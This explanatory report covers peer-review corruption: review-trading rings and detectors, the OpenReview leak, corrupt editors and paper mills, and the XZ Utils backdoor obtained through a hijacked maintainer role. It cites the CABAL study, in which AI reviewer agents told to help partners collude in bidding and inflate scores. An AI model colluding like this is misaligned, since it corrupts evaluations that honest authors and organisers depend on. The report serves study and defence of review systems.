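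Exchanging paper numbers carries its own risk, because whoever goes first gives a stranger evidence of misconduct. If a lasting partnership is worth W and being reported would mean a loss of L, going first is worthwhile when the chance that the stranger is a genuine trader is at least L/(W + L). With W = 40 and L = 30, that minimum is about 43%. People who post offers under recognisable accounts may therefore be taking a sensible risk, if they expect the partnership to last.

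Xing and Brian's assumption that an author will always learn whether a partner who received the paper kept the bargain looks too strong. Reviews are anonymous, so a partner who gave a low score could claim that the paper went to someone else, and a partner who never received it could take credit for another reviewer's praise. A screenshot might settle the matter, but it could be forged, and a real one is further evidence against the traders. On the other hand, people often return favours without calculating whether they will benefit, so some trades that should fail according to the model would still work.

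### What a trade gains, and who pays for it

No conference has released the bidding and assignment records needed to measure these trades directly, so the figures here come from simulations. Xing and Brian simulated a conference with 6,000 papers, 9,000 reviewers and three reviews per paper, and matched its size, scores and acceptance rate to public figures from real conferences. They gave every paper a true quality, which no real dataset contains, and ran the simulation with and without collusion.

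When two people traded reviews, their papers' chance of acceptance rose from 25.0% to 28.2%. The gain was modest partly because reviewers often weren't assigned their partner's paper. A simple collusive bid secured it 31% of the time, up from 0.3% without a bid. Even then, honest reviewers usually wrote the paper's other two reviews. The gain grew with ring size to a peak of 4.8 percentage points for rings of four, beyond which members competed for the same three reviewer places on each paper.

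When 5% of reviewers colluded in pairs and disguised their bids, 51 honest papers lost their places among about 1,500 acceptances. The number rose to 70 when the colluders also formed longer rings and manipulated the text similarity. The average true quality of the accepted papers fell by only 0.002, on a scale where the standard deviation across all papers is 1, because the displaced papers and their replacements were nearly all close to the acceptance threshold and so about equally good. The organisers would see nothing unusual in their summary statistics.

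That result depends partly on the simulated colluders' papers being, on average, as good as everyone else's. If researchers with weak papers are more eager to trade, quality would probably fall further.

In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern using AI agents as reviewers. They built a small conference with 140 reviewer profiles and 100 synthetic papers, and compared honest agents with agents told to help their partners. Collusive bidding raised the share of target papers reviewed by at least one ring member from under 30% to over 70%. Ring members scored those papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest co-reviewers did, although the size of that gap partly reflects the agents' instructions. Even when about half of the reviewing authors colluded, the 30 highest-scoring papers included about 23 of an independent grader's top 30, the same as without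 collusion.

Xing and Brian also estimated how many more reviewers would be willing to trade if reviews were easier to write. In a simulated population of 20,000 reviewers, 68% could sustain trading if they wrote inflated reviews by hand, and 92% could if AI helped. The figure for handwritten reviews ranged from 52% to 87% when they varied how much reviewers differ in how highly they value a favourable review, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

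### Detecting rings

A conference that wants to punish traders first has to find them. Xing and Brian tested four kinds of detector on their simulated bids and assignments, each set to flag no more than 5% of honest reviewers. None exceeded an F1 score of 0.322. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged reviewers who really are colluding, with recall, the share of colluders the detector flags:

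F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect detector scores 1, and low precision or low recall reduces the score. A search for people who bid on each other's papers did best, with 53% precision and 23% recall. If 450 of the 9,000 reviewers were colluding, it would catch about 104 of them and wrongly flag about 93 honest reviewers.

The 0.322 ceiling depends on the settings. When Xing and Brian allowed detectors to flag up to 10% of honest reviewers, the best score against simple pairs rose to 0.567. Colluders who added too many extra bids as cover also became easier to find, with a score of 0.416. But against colluders who used every form of evasion in the simulation at once, no detector scored above 0.228 at any setting.

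Tests with more realistic bids also found collusion rings hard to detect. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) added invented rings to real bids from a 2021 AI conference and to a partly synthetic dataset. Even when ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the group picked out by the best algorithm overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average. Honest specialists in a small field also bid on each other's papers, which makes a ring hard to tell from a research community.

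Organisers can also look for signs of collusion in the scores. In *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026) find suspected groups by clustering reviewers with similar research profiles. They then test each group using an idea from Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auctions, which charge each bidder according to how their presence changes the outcome for everyone else. The test deletes all the group's reviews, recalculates which papers the conference would accept and counts how many of the group's own papers drop out. It repeats this for randomly chosen groups of the same size, and flags the suspected group if it loses more papers than almost all of them. Two further tests measure how far the group's reviews lower the scores of outsiders' papers, and how much reviewers disagree about the group's own papers.

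Rabinovitz and colleagues report high sensitivity with few false alarms on data from ICLR 2021. The public data did not show who had reviewed what, so they reconstructed the assignments and inserted the collusion themselves. Their method also requires most reviewers to be honest. Its comparison with random groups may be a weakness in practice, because honest specialists in a small field, unlike random reviewers, often judge one another's papers and may sincerely like them. A flag is therefore a reason to read the reviews closely but weak grounds for punishing anyone.

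Deterrence may not require catching most traders. Under Xing and Brian's assumptions, which include a penalty worth five inflated reviews, trading becomes unsustainable for a typical pair once each inflated review has an 11% chance of detection. Even with a detector that flags 23% of colluders, the real chance of punishment is much lower than 23%, because nearly half of those flagged are innocent and a conference can't punish people on a flag alone. Conferences could also make the penalty heavier. In 2026, ICML announced "cascading desk rejections" (rejections without review) for collusion and other abuses.

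### Preventing trades through the assignment

Organisers can also stop traders from getting each other's papers without identifying anyone. For its 2027 conference, AAAI bars its software from assigning two authors to review each other's papers if both bid to do so. If such a pairing would arise without mutual bids, the software avoids it where possible, and the programme committee audits the reviews in any that remain. Cui and colleagues report that the standard algorithm would have produced 950 pairs with mutual bids in the first phase of AAAI 2026, and that their replacement produced none. Dropping the penalty on such pairs would have improved the overall match between papers and reviewers by only about 0.1%. Most of the 950 may have been innocent, since people in the same field are often interested in each other's work.

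A ring of three escapes this rule if each member reviews the next one's paper. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein, 2021) studies assignments that also exclude longer loops, but these loops are common among honest reviewers too, so excluding them restricts the assignment more. Even against pairs, the rule did surprisingly little in Xing and Brian's simulation, reducing the success rate of a simple collusive bid from 31% to 26%. Often only one of the two traders is assigned the other's paper, which creates no loop. That trader can still write the inflated review and have the favour returned at a later conference.

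Randomised assignment works against rings of any shape. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which organisers cap the probability that any given reviewer gets any given paper, for example at 50%. The algorithm first finds the probabilities that give the best expected match under the cap, then draws a complete assignment that follows them. With a 50% cap, a colluder has at most a 50% chance of getting a partner's paper, whatever they bid. The same cap limits anyone who wants a rival's paper in order to reject it.

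This means some papers go to less suitable reviewers. On data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, a 50% cap kept 90.8% of the best possible total match score. AAAI 2026 kept 97.2% with a randomised method that also discouraged mutual bids and sought reviewers from different regions. In Xing and Brian's simulation, a 35% cap cut the success rate of the most effective attack from 67% to 31%, while honest reviewers' matches kept 96.8% of their quality.

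Xing and Brian also find that randomisation makes it harder for traders to check up on each other, a benefit that earlier work had apparently missed. A trader can free-ride by not bidding on the partner's paper. The partner sees only that the paper went to someone else, which can also happen when the trader did bid. If bids succeed 67% of the time, an honest trader fails three times in a row only about 4% of the time, so three failures are good grounds for suspicion. If bids succeed 31% of the time, this happens to an honest trader about a third of the time. At the lower rate, partners who end the deal after three failures will break up many sound partnerships, but those who wait longer let free riders continue.

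With the paper's numbers, a rule that breaks up fewer than 10% of honest partnerships must allow at least 6.2 failures in a row under randomisation, but a rule that deters free riders can allow at most 5.4, so no rule does both. The margin is narrow and depends on assumed values, so the direction of the effect is more useful than the exact figures. Xing and Brian recommend that conferences publish the cap, because traders who know about it will find it harder to tell betrayal from bad luck. Colleagues who trust each other, like the members of the older rings, have less need to check, so they would lose less.

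Dropping bids would not solve the problem, because colluders can also manipulate the text similarity. *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2025) used papers and reviewers from NeurIPS 2023 to simulate an author and a reviewer working together to appear well matched. Of the reviewers who began in 1,001st place for a paper, 67% reached the top five, despite not working on similar topics. Requiring every reviewer's profile to contain ten past papers reduced the figure to 19%. Another advantage of randomisation is that a cap on the chance of any pairing still holds when colluders have manipulated the text similarity.

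### The OpenReview leak as a test of anonymity

Conferences hide reviewers' names largely so that authors cannot reward or punish them. The OpenReview leak in late 2025 removed that protection partway through a review.

According to ICLR, the organisers of its 2026 conference learned of the weakness on the morning of November 27, and OpenReview fixed it within about an hour. It may have been in use since November 11, and by the time it was fixed somebody had collected the names for more than 10,000 papers, which ICLR puts at 45% of the conference. The next day the organisers found that someone had posted public comments identifying the reviewers of 600 papers. They also learned of possible attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers, and found that people who were neither had harassed several reviewers and offered them bribes.

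ICLR froze the discussion and restored every review and score to its state before the discussion began, which was also before the weakness existed. This reset discarded genuine changes of mind along with any that people had bought or forced. ICLR also gave each paper a new area chair, so that an adversary would no longer know whom to approach, and the new area chairs had to judge how the discussion would have ended. The same weakness may have exposed NeurIPS's 2025 reviewing, and NeurIPS warned in *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* that anyone exploiting the leaked names could face a ban or referral to institutional authorities.

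Reports of bribes and threats began as soon as reviewers' names became public, which is good evidence that anonymity had been keeping both away. We don't know how many reviewers would have given in. ICLR has not published a count of the approaches, and restoring the scores removed most of their effect. ICLR's retrospective said that acceptance decisions had followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that its response had worked. That is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but in Xing and Brian's simulation dozens of papers changed places without visibly affecting the totals.

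Anonymity can also protect colluders, as in Littman's account of reviewers who changed their display names. But it mostly helps against trades between strangers, because an author can't easily confirm which review a partner wrote. The leaked list would have let traders look that up.

### The alleged sale of a verdict

A reviewer who sells a favourable verdict is paid immediately in money, so he doesn't need a paper of his own or a partner who will return the favour, as reviewers who trade verdicts do. The buyer and seller can deal once and never meet again, whereas a trade relies on repeated rounds to keep both sides cooperating.

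The Scientist's *Publisher Investigates an Alleged Peer Review Extortion Attempt*, an article first published by Retraction Watch, describes a possible example from 2026. Tushar Sen, an independent researcher in New Delhi, had submitted a paper on malware to *Security and Privacy*, a journal owned by Wiley. On May 15 he received an email from someone claiming to be a reviewer, who offered to revise the paper with him for payment and then recommend acceptance. The sender never named a price, and Sen did not reply. On May 20 the sender wrote that he was waiting for an answer before submitting a rejection, and on May 23 he wrote that he had recommended rejection. Sen says the journal rejected the paper the same day, with two reviews that raised concerns similar to those in the earlier email.

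If the emails are genuine, the similarity would suggest that the sender had access to the review, but nobody has confirmed that they are genuine. Wiley has copies and screenshots but says it cannot vouch for them. Retraction Watch asked Sen to forward the original messages but did not receive them. The sender's address does not match that of any reviewer the journal invited, although a reviewer could have written from another account. The same address appears on several mathematics papers whose author claims affiliations with two Algerian universities, but both departments told Retraction Watch that they had no such person. As a precaution, Wiley reconsidered the decision without the feedback of the reviewer in question. It describes the case as isolated and was still investigating when the article appeared.

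If the account is accurate, the journal's anonymity rules made the approach possible. *Security and Privacy* tells reviewers who the authors are but hides reviewers' names from authors, so a corrupt reviewer can offer to sell an author a favourable review while staying anonymous. At a conference that hides both authors' and reviewers' names, the reviewer would first have to work out who wrote the paper.

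A sale also requires trust, because an author who pays before the review may get nothing for it, and a reviewer who delivers first may never be paid. A seller can pressure the author by threatening to reject the paper, as the sender allegedly did, but the threat gives the author a reason to complain. An author who refuses to pay has done nothing wrong and may have the demand in writing, whereas partners in a trade have both broken the rules, so either one risks punishment by reporting the other.

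## Corrupt editors and control over who reviews

Members of a review ring have to get themselves assigned to one another's papers, and they often fail. A corrupt handling editor makes the assignments himself and can usually overrule a reviewer who objects.

Some publishers let handling editors choose the reviewers and overrule them, while others don't, according to *Current policies governing editorial conflicts of interest are ineffective* (Liu, AlShebli and Rahwan, 2023). PLOS ONE, a very large journal open to every field of science, gives its editors a lot of freedom. According to Retraction Watch, they are outside scientists who run the review and decide on acceptance, with only as much help from staff as they ask for. *Quantifying the distribution of editorial power and manuscript decision bias* (2017) counted 6,934 of these editors and warned that it would be hard to monitor them individually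 at a journal of that size.

### The PLOS ONE network of 2022

In March 2022 an editor at PLOS ONE noticed that one author had submitted at least 40 manuscripts in ten months. The journal's ethics team checked who had written and handled the suspect papers and found that some names recurred. Within a month the team's list grew from 50 submissions to more than 300, about 100 of them already published.

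Retraction Watch reported that the authors often asked for a particular editor. Authors and editors had not disclosed that they had recently worked together or shared an employer, and the editors invited reviewers who also had undisclosed ties to the authors. A paper could therefore get through peer review without anyone independent reading it.

The submissions named more than 1,700 authors, but about three quarters of them appeared only once, and the journal thought these authors were probably not mainly responsible. A core of 41 authors and editors each took part in ten or more submissions. Authors requested one editor for a quarter of all the submissions, and that editor handled more than 30. About three quarters of the editors involved had joined the board since 2020, when the submissions began to arrive. That timing would fit infiltration, although PLOS did not establish why the editors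 had joined. Renee Hoch, who managed the ethics team, speculated that a group had sold authors help with getting published, but said the journal didn't know exactly what had happened.

PLOS ONE retracted the first 20 papers in August. The three authors who replied to Retraction Watch all objected. One wrote that he had asked for two other editors and that PLOS staff had chosen the one who handled his paper. Another said that nobody on his team had published with their editor before, and that the authors were suffering for something they had not done. Hoch said that the case did not concern the content of the articles. Readers can therefore infer from the retractions that the review was compromised, but not whether the research is sound.

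### Searching a whole journal for suspect editors

PLOS ONE names the editor who handled each article, so outsiders can also look for patterns. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, PNAS, August 2025) examined 276,956 PLOS ONE articles and the 18,329 editors who had accepted them. The journal had retracted 702 of these articles, and 2,241 had comments on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers and mostly report problems.

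An editor who handled several retracted papers may be corrupt, or may have handled many papers in a year when the journal's retraction rate was high. To tell which, Richardson and colleagues compared each editor's record with what chance would produce. They assigned each article a probability of retraction based on when the journal published it. If articles were retracted independently with those probabilities, an editor's number of retractions would follow a Poisson binomial distribution, which describes the number of "yes" outcomes in a series of independent yes-or-no trials whose probabilities differ.

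Suppose an editor accepted 20 articles from a year in which the journal retracted 0.5% of its output, and 20 from a year in which it retracted 0.1%. The expected number of retractions is

20 × 0.005 + 20 × 0.001 = 0.12.

The chance of three or more retractions is about 1 in 4,200. If all 18,329 editors had handled the same mix of articles, about four of them would reach three by chance, so this result is weaker evidence against him than it would be if he were the only editor tested.

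Richardson and colleagues corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the editors by how improbable their records are, starting with the least probable, and finds the largest number k for which the k-th editor's probability p satisfies

p ≤ 0.05 × k / 18,329.

It then flags the first k editors. If the model of chance is right, on average no more than 5% of those flagged should be false alarms. The test flagged 22 editors for retractions. At k = 22 the limit is about 1 in 17,000, so the editor in the example would not have been flagged. The same test flagged 33 editors for articles that drew comments on PubPeer.

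The study flagged 45 PLOS ONE editors in total, including some whose own submissions had gone unusually often to other flagged editors. The 45 made up 0.25% of the journal's editors but had handled 1.3% of its articles and 30.2% of its retracted ones. Twenty-five of them had also written articles that the journal retracted. The busiest of the 45 had accepted 852 articles. If each article had two reviews, an adversary working through reviewers would have had to control about 1,700 reports to decide as many papers.

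The percentages translate into these approximate numbers:

| | 45 flagged editors | All other editors |
|---|---|---|
| Articles handled | 3,600 | 273,400 |
| Articles later retracted | 212 | 490 |
| Share retracted | 5.9% | 0.18% |

The flagged editors' articles were thus about 33 times as likely to be retracted. Some of that gap arises because the study selected editors with many retractions. The more serious problem is that journals don't examine all editors equally. Once they suspect an editor, they go through everything that editor handled, as PLOS did when its list grew from 50 submissions to 300.

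Unequal scrutiny could produce the whole gap. Suppose 6% of every editor's articles had faults that justified retraction, and the journal found all of these faults when it checked an editor's full record but only 3% of them when it didn't. It would then retract 6% of the suspected editors' articles and 0.18% of everyone else's. Those are almost exactly the observed rates, although no editor in this example behaved worse than any other.

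Retractions also come in batches, which breaks the test's assumption that they are independent. The 2022 investigation covered about 100 published papers, which could make up almost half of the flagged editors' 212 retractions. PLOS retracted papers in that series because of concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review, so the study partly counts an editor's suspicious ties as evidence against the same editor. Uneven attention to editors can also create spurious trends, as Richardson and colleagues acknowledge for uneven attention to fields.

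Still, scrutiny can't explain everything the study found. One tightly connected group of editors, who served in four countries between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their own submissions to one another. That pattern was in the journal's records whether or not anyone investigated. PLOS ONE has since retracted more than half of the articles the group accepted, and it is hard to believe that fully examining a typical editor's articles would lead to retractions at that rate. So the study is good evidence that some editors worked together, but the 33-fold gap is a poor measure of how much worse their articles were than everyone else's.

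The researchers ran the same analysis on the ten journals with the most retracted and criticised articles at Hindawi, another publisher that names its editors. They flagged 53 editors for retractions, six of them at more than one journal. Hindawi also retracted papers in bulk, so these results have the same weakness as the PLOS ONE figures.

The researchers had no editors' names for conferences run by IEEE, an engineering society, so they treated each conference as if it were one editor. They flagged 84 conferences for their retractions. They also searched for "tortured phrases", the strange wording produced when software disguises copied text. At least seven conference series, each lasting three years or more, had an abnormal number of articles with such phrases every year they ran. The same organisers may have stayed on from year to year, but the researchers could not confirm this from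 the data.

### Guest editors and special issues

Special issues have made it easier for someone who wants to abuse an editor's position to get one. A special issue is a collection of articles on one theme, which a journal entrusts to a guest editor. *The Issue with Special Issues* (Crosetto, Gómez Barreiro and Hanson, 2026) calls the recent growth of special issues the largest delegation of editorial power in the history of scientific publishing. Its dataset of about 110,000 special issues, which five publishers released between 2015 and 2025, includes more than 200,000 guest editors.

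Some of these publishers ask a would-be guest editor for no more than 350 words. The Royal Society, whose *Philosophical Transactions* consist of special issues, asks for an outline of about 5,500 words that argues for the topic and its timing. Guest editors mostly work unpaid, and they bring in authors and reviewers from their own networks. Where authors pay to publish, the publisher earns money from each extra article, so it has a reason to be lenient with both the guest editor and the papers.

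Hindawi is the largest case. According to Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues*, it retracted more than 10,000 papers between late 2022 and early 2024, and in 2023 it temporarily stopped publishing special issues, citing manipulated peer review. Liu and colleagues found that in 6.68% of papers in Hindawi's special issues, compared with 1% in its normal issues, the editor worked at the same institution as an author or had recently published with one. Favouritism could explain the difference, but so could narrow themes with few available experts.

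We cannot tell from the number of retractions how many guest editors were corrupt, because an outsider with false reviewer accounts can deceive an honest editor. A corrupt guest editor can also run the false accounts himself, which leaves no accomplices among the reviewers who might expose him. In the case COPE described, three guest editors had nine such accounts.

Crosetto and colleagues measured how often guest editors publish their own articles in the special issues they edit. Excluding editorials, guest editors wrote or co-wrote about one in seven articles in their own issues. This can be innocent, since guest editors are usually experts on the theme. Crosetto and colleagues therefore set a limit of a third of an issue's articles, which was more lenient than any limit they found among major publishers. More than 1,000 special issues a year still exceeded it. About 28,000 guest editors,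 roughly one in seven, had been involved in at least one such issue.

Crosetto and colleagues do not call it fraud when guest editors publish in the issues they edit, and they know of no publisher that lets guest editors handle their own articles. But they argue that a publisher, which must have someone else at the journal judge those articles, would find it hard to reject work from a person who supplies free labour and a network of authors. This is closer to capture than to bribery, because the publisher depends on the person whose paper it is judging.

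In July 2025 the publisher Frontiers began retracting 122 articles from five journals. Retraction Watch's *Frontiers to retract 122 articles* reports that the investigation started when a reader noticed undisclosed conflicts of interest in the review of one paper. Frontiers then checked the authors' other submissions and their co-authors, and described a network of about 35 potentially colluding authors. It linked the network to more than 4,000 articles at seven other publishers and offered to share its methods with them. In one paper that readers had criticised, a reviewer had previously published with one of the authors and was also an editor of the special collection in which the paper appeared.

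Frontiers could not determine whether all the authors, editors and reviewers knew about the misconduct, according to the retraction notices. The company says its screening software now also checks the conflict-of-interest statements of reviewers and handling editors.

After June 2026, Elsevier's *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules* retracted 120 papers from guest-edited special issues. The notices refer to "systematic, coordinated, and widespread manipulation of the peer-review process". Elsevier told Retraction Watch that it learned of possible manipulation in 2025, widened its investigation to more recent special issues and then tightened its checks on guest editors. It did not say in its statement whether the guest editors took part or were deceived.

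The journal had grown from nearly 5,000 articles in 2023 to more than 9,600 in 2024. Fabian Wittmers, a researcher at Oregon State University, has reported 352 of its articles as suspect since April 2025. Only one was among those retracted for manipulated review. If he had picked 352 articles at random from the roughly 20,000 published in 2024 and 2025, we would expect about two to be among them. Wittmers and Elsevier were evidently finding different problems, so the 120 retractions are a poor guide to how many bad papers the journal published.

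At *Science of the Total Environment*, another Elsevier journal, an editor reported the false reviews. A notice that mentions only manipulated peer review therefore doesn't show whether the editor cheated or was deceived.

### Brokers and bribes

Some businesses sell publication in journals. Richardson and colleagues studied one of them, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), whose website lists journals in which it says it can guarantee publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024, and 188 journals appeared on it at some point. Seventeen of these were suspected of being "hijacked", meaning that a paper mill had gained complete editorial control of a once-legitimate journal.

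ARDA's customers often need a journal in Scopus or a similar database, because some universities give credit only for those. Scopus later dropped a third of the indexed journals that ARDA had listed in 2020 (13 of 39), compared with 0.5% of all the journals Scopus covered that year. But a broker that can switch journals loses little when a database drops one. After Scopus dropped one group of journals, ARDA replaced them on its website with new ones.

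A broker could guarantee publication without an editor's help, by using false reviewers or resubmitting a paper until some journal accepts it. But some of what ARDA's journals published is hard to explain if an honest editor was reading it, because even an editor too overworked to catch forged data would surely notice an article on the wrong subject. A journal about HIV/AIDS care published an article on roasting hazelnuts, and one about special education published an article on detecting malware. In the five journals the researchers checked closely, between 34% and 98.7% of articles fell outside the journal's stated subject.

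The researchers also traced 2,213 articles connected by duplicated images. Articles that shared images tended to come out with the same publishers at around the same time. Richardson and colleagues consider this consistent with brokers who control some decisions at certain journals and can place a whole batch at once. A paper mill that sent each batch to whichever journals were careless at the time would produce a similar pattern.

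Brokers can reward editors with authorship as well as money. *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021) matched offers on the website of a Russia-based mill, "International Publisher" LLC, with papers that later appeared. In some offers, the mill openly reserved one place on the author list for an editor of the journal. Of 21 identified papers in journals owned by the publisher MDPI, 20 had co-authors associated with the same Eastern European country, and some of these co-authors edited MDPI journals or special issues. The study infers that they had a different relationship with the mill from customers who paid for a place.

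When the mill adds the editor as an author, it gives up one authorship it could have sold, and the editor gets a publication that counts towards promotion. Unlike cash, co-authorship leaves a public trace. The study found that this pattern of co-authorship was a good predictor of other dishonest papers in MDPI journals.

Direct offers of money are harder to document. Richardson and colleagues cite reports that agents for paper mills have tried to bribe journal editors, and that editors have been offered large sums to publish selected manuscripts quickly. An offer shows only that the mills think some editors might accept. Most academic editors are volunteers, so they earn nothing from their journals for refusing.

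In October 2026 Rao Yi, a prominent Chinese scientist, publicly accused the editor-in-chief of the journal *Cancer Cell* of soliciting and taking bribes. The journal's publisher, Cell Press, commissioned an outside investigation. On October 29 Cell Press announced that the investigation was essentially finished and had found no evidence for the accusation, according to Caixin's *知名学者饶毅指顶级学术期刊主编索贿，出版社调查未发现证据* (2026). It said the investigators had asked the accusers for evidence and received nothing that substantiated the allegations. Rao responded the next day that the editor should either resign or sue him for defamation. Because the accusation remains unsupported, it isn't evidence that editors at leading journals take bribes.

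### Overload, acquaintance and corruption

An overloaded editor can make many of the same bad decisions as a corrupt one, such as accepting the reviewers an author suggests, settling for two superficial reports and approving the paper within weeks. But an overloaded editor should be hasty with everyone's papers, while a corrupt one favours particular authors, so checking which authors send papers to which editors helps tell them apart.

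The PLOS ONE data allow a rough version of this comparison. Richardson and colleagues flagged 88 editors for accepting unusually many articles within 30 days of submission, but found only seven authors whose papers went to those editors more often than expected by chance. For the 22 editors flagged for retractions, they found 21 such authors. They could reliably identify only 8.8% of the journal's authors, so both author counts are probably far too low. The contrast still suggests that editors at PLOS ONE accepted papers quickly mostly because of their working habits, since the journal had at first encouraged them to be quick.

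Acquaintance is harder to separate from corruption, because honest editors also know their authors. An editor who understands a paper well probably works on similar problems and has often worked with the people who wrote it. Liu and colleagues analysed half a million papers from six publishers and found that ties were most common at PNAS, a prestigious journal, where the editor had recently published with an author or worked at the same institution in 15.3% of papers.

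Liu and colleagues also found that editors accepted papers by recent collaborators faster than typical papers in the same journal and year. Delays were shorter when the tie was closer, and the difference disappeared when the editor and author had only worked together in a team of 20 or more. Differences in how often the papers were later cited didn't explain this pattern, but favouritism would. However, editors may also find willing reviewers more quickly for work they know well, and the researchers stress that their data can't show what caused the faster acceptance.

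Rules against handling a collaborator's paper have had mixed results. PNAS introduced one in 2011, and four years later 6.9% of its papers had an editor who had published with an author in the previous two years, compared with a projected 13.3% without the rule. When PNAS extended the period to four years, and when PLOS introduced a milder rule of its own, Liu and colleagues detected no effect. Liu and colleagues also estimate that in 30% of cases where the editor had a tie to an author, the journal had no equally suitable editor without one, so strict enforcement would have meant using a less suitable editor.

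In October 2026, a team that included researchers at the University of Toulouse presented EditorCheck, a tool that identifies the editor who handled an article and searches a database for earlier papers the editor wrote with the article's authors. Retraction Watch's *Thousands of research studies violate journal policies* (2026) reported that over 10,000 papers from two publishers broke the publishers' own rules, and ScienceWatchdog.id's *Ribuan Artikel Ilmiah Memiliki Potensi Konflik Kepentingan antara Editor dan Penulis* (2026) gives the exact number as 10,695.

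Pesquisa FAPESP's *Mundo pequeno* reports that the tool found more than 8,000 breaches among 340,000 PLOS articles, or about 2.4%, and about 2,500 among 172,000 MDPI articles, or about 1.5%. The rates are not directly comparable, because PLOS bars editors from handling papers by anyone they have published with in the past five years, while MDPI's limit is three. An editor who handles a paper by someone they last published with four years ago breaks PLOS's rule but not MDPI's, so PLOS's higher rate does not mean that its editors are less honest.

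The tool's developers say that a breach does not necessarily mean the review was dishonest. Co-authors on a paper with hundreds of names may never have spoken to each other. Jesús Mena-Chalco, a Brazilian computer scientist, told Pesquisa FAPESP that even on a paper with ten authors, one person often coordinates the work while the others barely interact. In a small speciality, every competent editor may have published with the authors. EditorCheck also doesn't show whether an editor chose independent reviewers and followed their advice, which matters more for the paper than whether the editor once worked with its author.

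A clean result doesn't prove independence either. Mena-Chalco pointed out that scientists who have never written a paper together may be close friends or sit on the same committees, which publication databases don't record. An editor who sells acceptances to strangers would also pass the check every time. EditorCheck is therefore most useful before review begins, when a journal can still ask the editor about the tie or give the paper to someone else. PLOS helped test EditorCheck, whose developers want publishers to apply their own rules systematically.

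In the 2022 case, PLOS had much stronger grounds for suspicion than a shared paper. The ties were undisclosed, they extended to the reviewers, and the same people recurred across hundreds of submissions. Hoch said the problem might not seem severe in one or two articles but became very concerning across 100 or 300.

Rejected papers might show the difference even better. An honest editor who handles his friends' papers should reject some of them, while one who sells acceptances would reject a customer's paper only by mistake. Journals have records of rejections, but outsiders usually see only the accepted papers, often without the handling editor's name. When Liu and colleagues asked 30 of the largest publishers for data on handling editors, the few that replied all refused.

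## Gaining or faking approval in open-source software, by people and by AI agents

A small open-source project may leave all of its checking to one person, whereas a journal divides it between editors and reviewers. Anyone may read an open-source program's code and propose changes, but a maintainer decides which ones go in. On GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, a contributor submits a change as a "pull request". A maintainer reads it, may ask for corrections, and then merges or rejects it. Maintainers also publish new versions of the program.

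A maintainer's approval is a security check because nearly everyone else relies on it. Few users read a program's code. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora, which combine thousands of open-source programs into an operating system, choose when to adopt a new version but can't reread every line. A harmful change that a maintainer approves can therefore reach many computers through ordinary updates. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through software they already trust.

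The maintainer is the reviewer, the contributor is the reviewed party, and the program's users are the principal. An adversary can try to get a harmful change past an honest maintainer, or can become a maintainer and approve it.

### How "Jia Tan" became a maintainer of XZ Utils

Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a set of tools for compressing files, as an unpaid hobby. On some Linux systems, the server that handles remote logins loads part of XZ, so whoever controlled XZ could attack those systems.

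In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless change to the project's mailing list. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses the project's emails and code history to reconstruct what followed. Jia Tan went on to send useful changes, and Collin merged the first in February 2022. In April a "Jigar Kumar" complained that changes sat on the list for years, although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might take on a bigger role.

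The emails became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On June 29 Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

By the end of December 2022, 14 months after the first patch, Jia Tan could merge changes without asking anyone. Jia Tan published a release in March 2023 and also gained influence over where outsiders would report problems. Bug reports now went to both maintainers, Google's automated testing service sent its findings to Jia Tan, and the project's web page moved to a site that Jia Tan controlled. A helpful co-maintainer might have made any of these changes.

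In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ containing hidden malicious code. On affected systems it created a backdoor, a secret way for the attacker to run commands without logging in. Some of the code was in test files that nobody would normally read closely. Another part was only in the package that distributions downloaded, so a person who read all the public source code would not have seen the whole attack. Debian added the release to its development version two days later.

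Linux distributions act as a second set of reviewers. In early March, Red Hat's systems began to report memory errors in XZ. Jia Tan published a supposed fix as a distraction, then quietly replaced the malicious files and released another version. On March 25, someone using the name "Hans Jansen" asked Debian to adopt that version. Others using unknown names supported the request, and Debian adopted the version two days later.

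The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculates that the attacker had sped up by then because a developer had proposed a change to another program on February 29. The change would have stopped the login server from loading XZ, apparently defeating the attack.

Andres Freund, a developer from outside the project, reported the backdoor privately on March 28 and publicly the next day. Bachmeyer (2024) recalls in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that Freund's report included timings of rejected logins. An affected server took much longer than a clean one to reject a login to an account that didn't exist. Bachmeyer doubted that the parts of the backdoor known by mid-April could explain that delay.

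The malicious release had been public for 34 days and had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora. Nobody whose job was to approve it had found the backdoor. According to the *Timeline*, nobody seems to have discovered a serious supply-chain attack on a popular open-source program before this one. But an outsider found it by noticing a delay, so we can't infer much from the lack of earlier known cases.

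### What the record establishes about the accounts

The public record shows what each account wrote, which changes Jia Tan merged, and that Jia Tan's releases contained a backdoor. It does not establish who Jia Tan was, whether several people shared the name, or whether the same people also ran the accounts of Kumar, Ens and Jansen.

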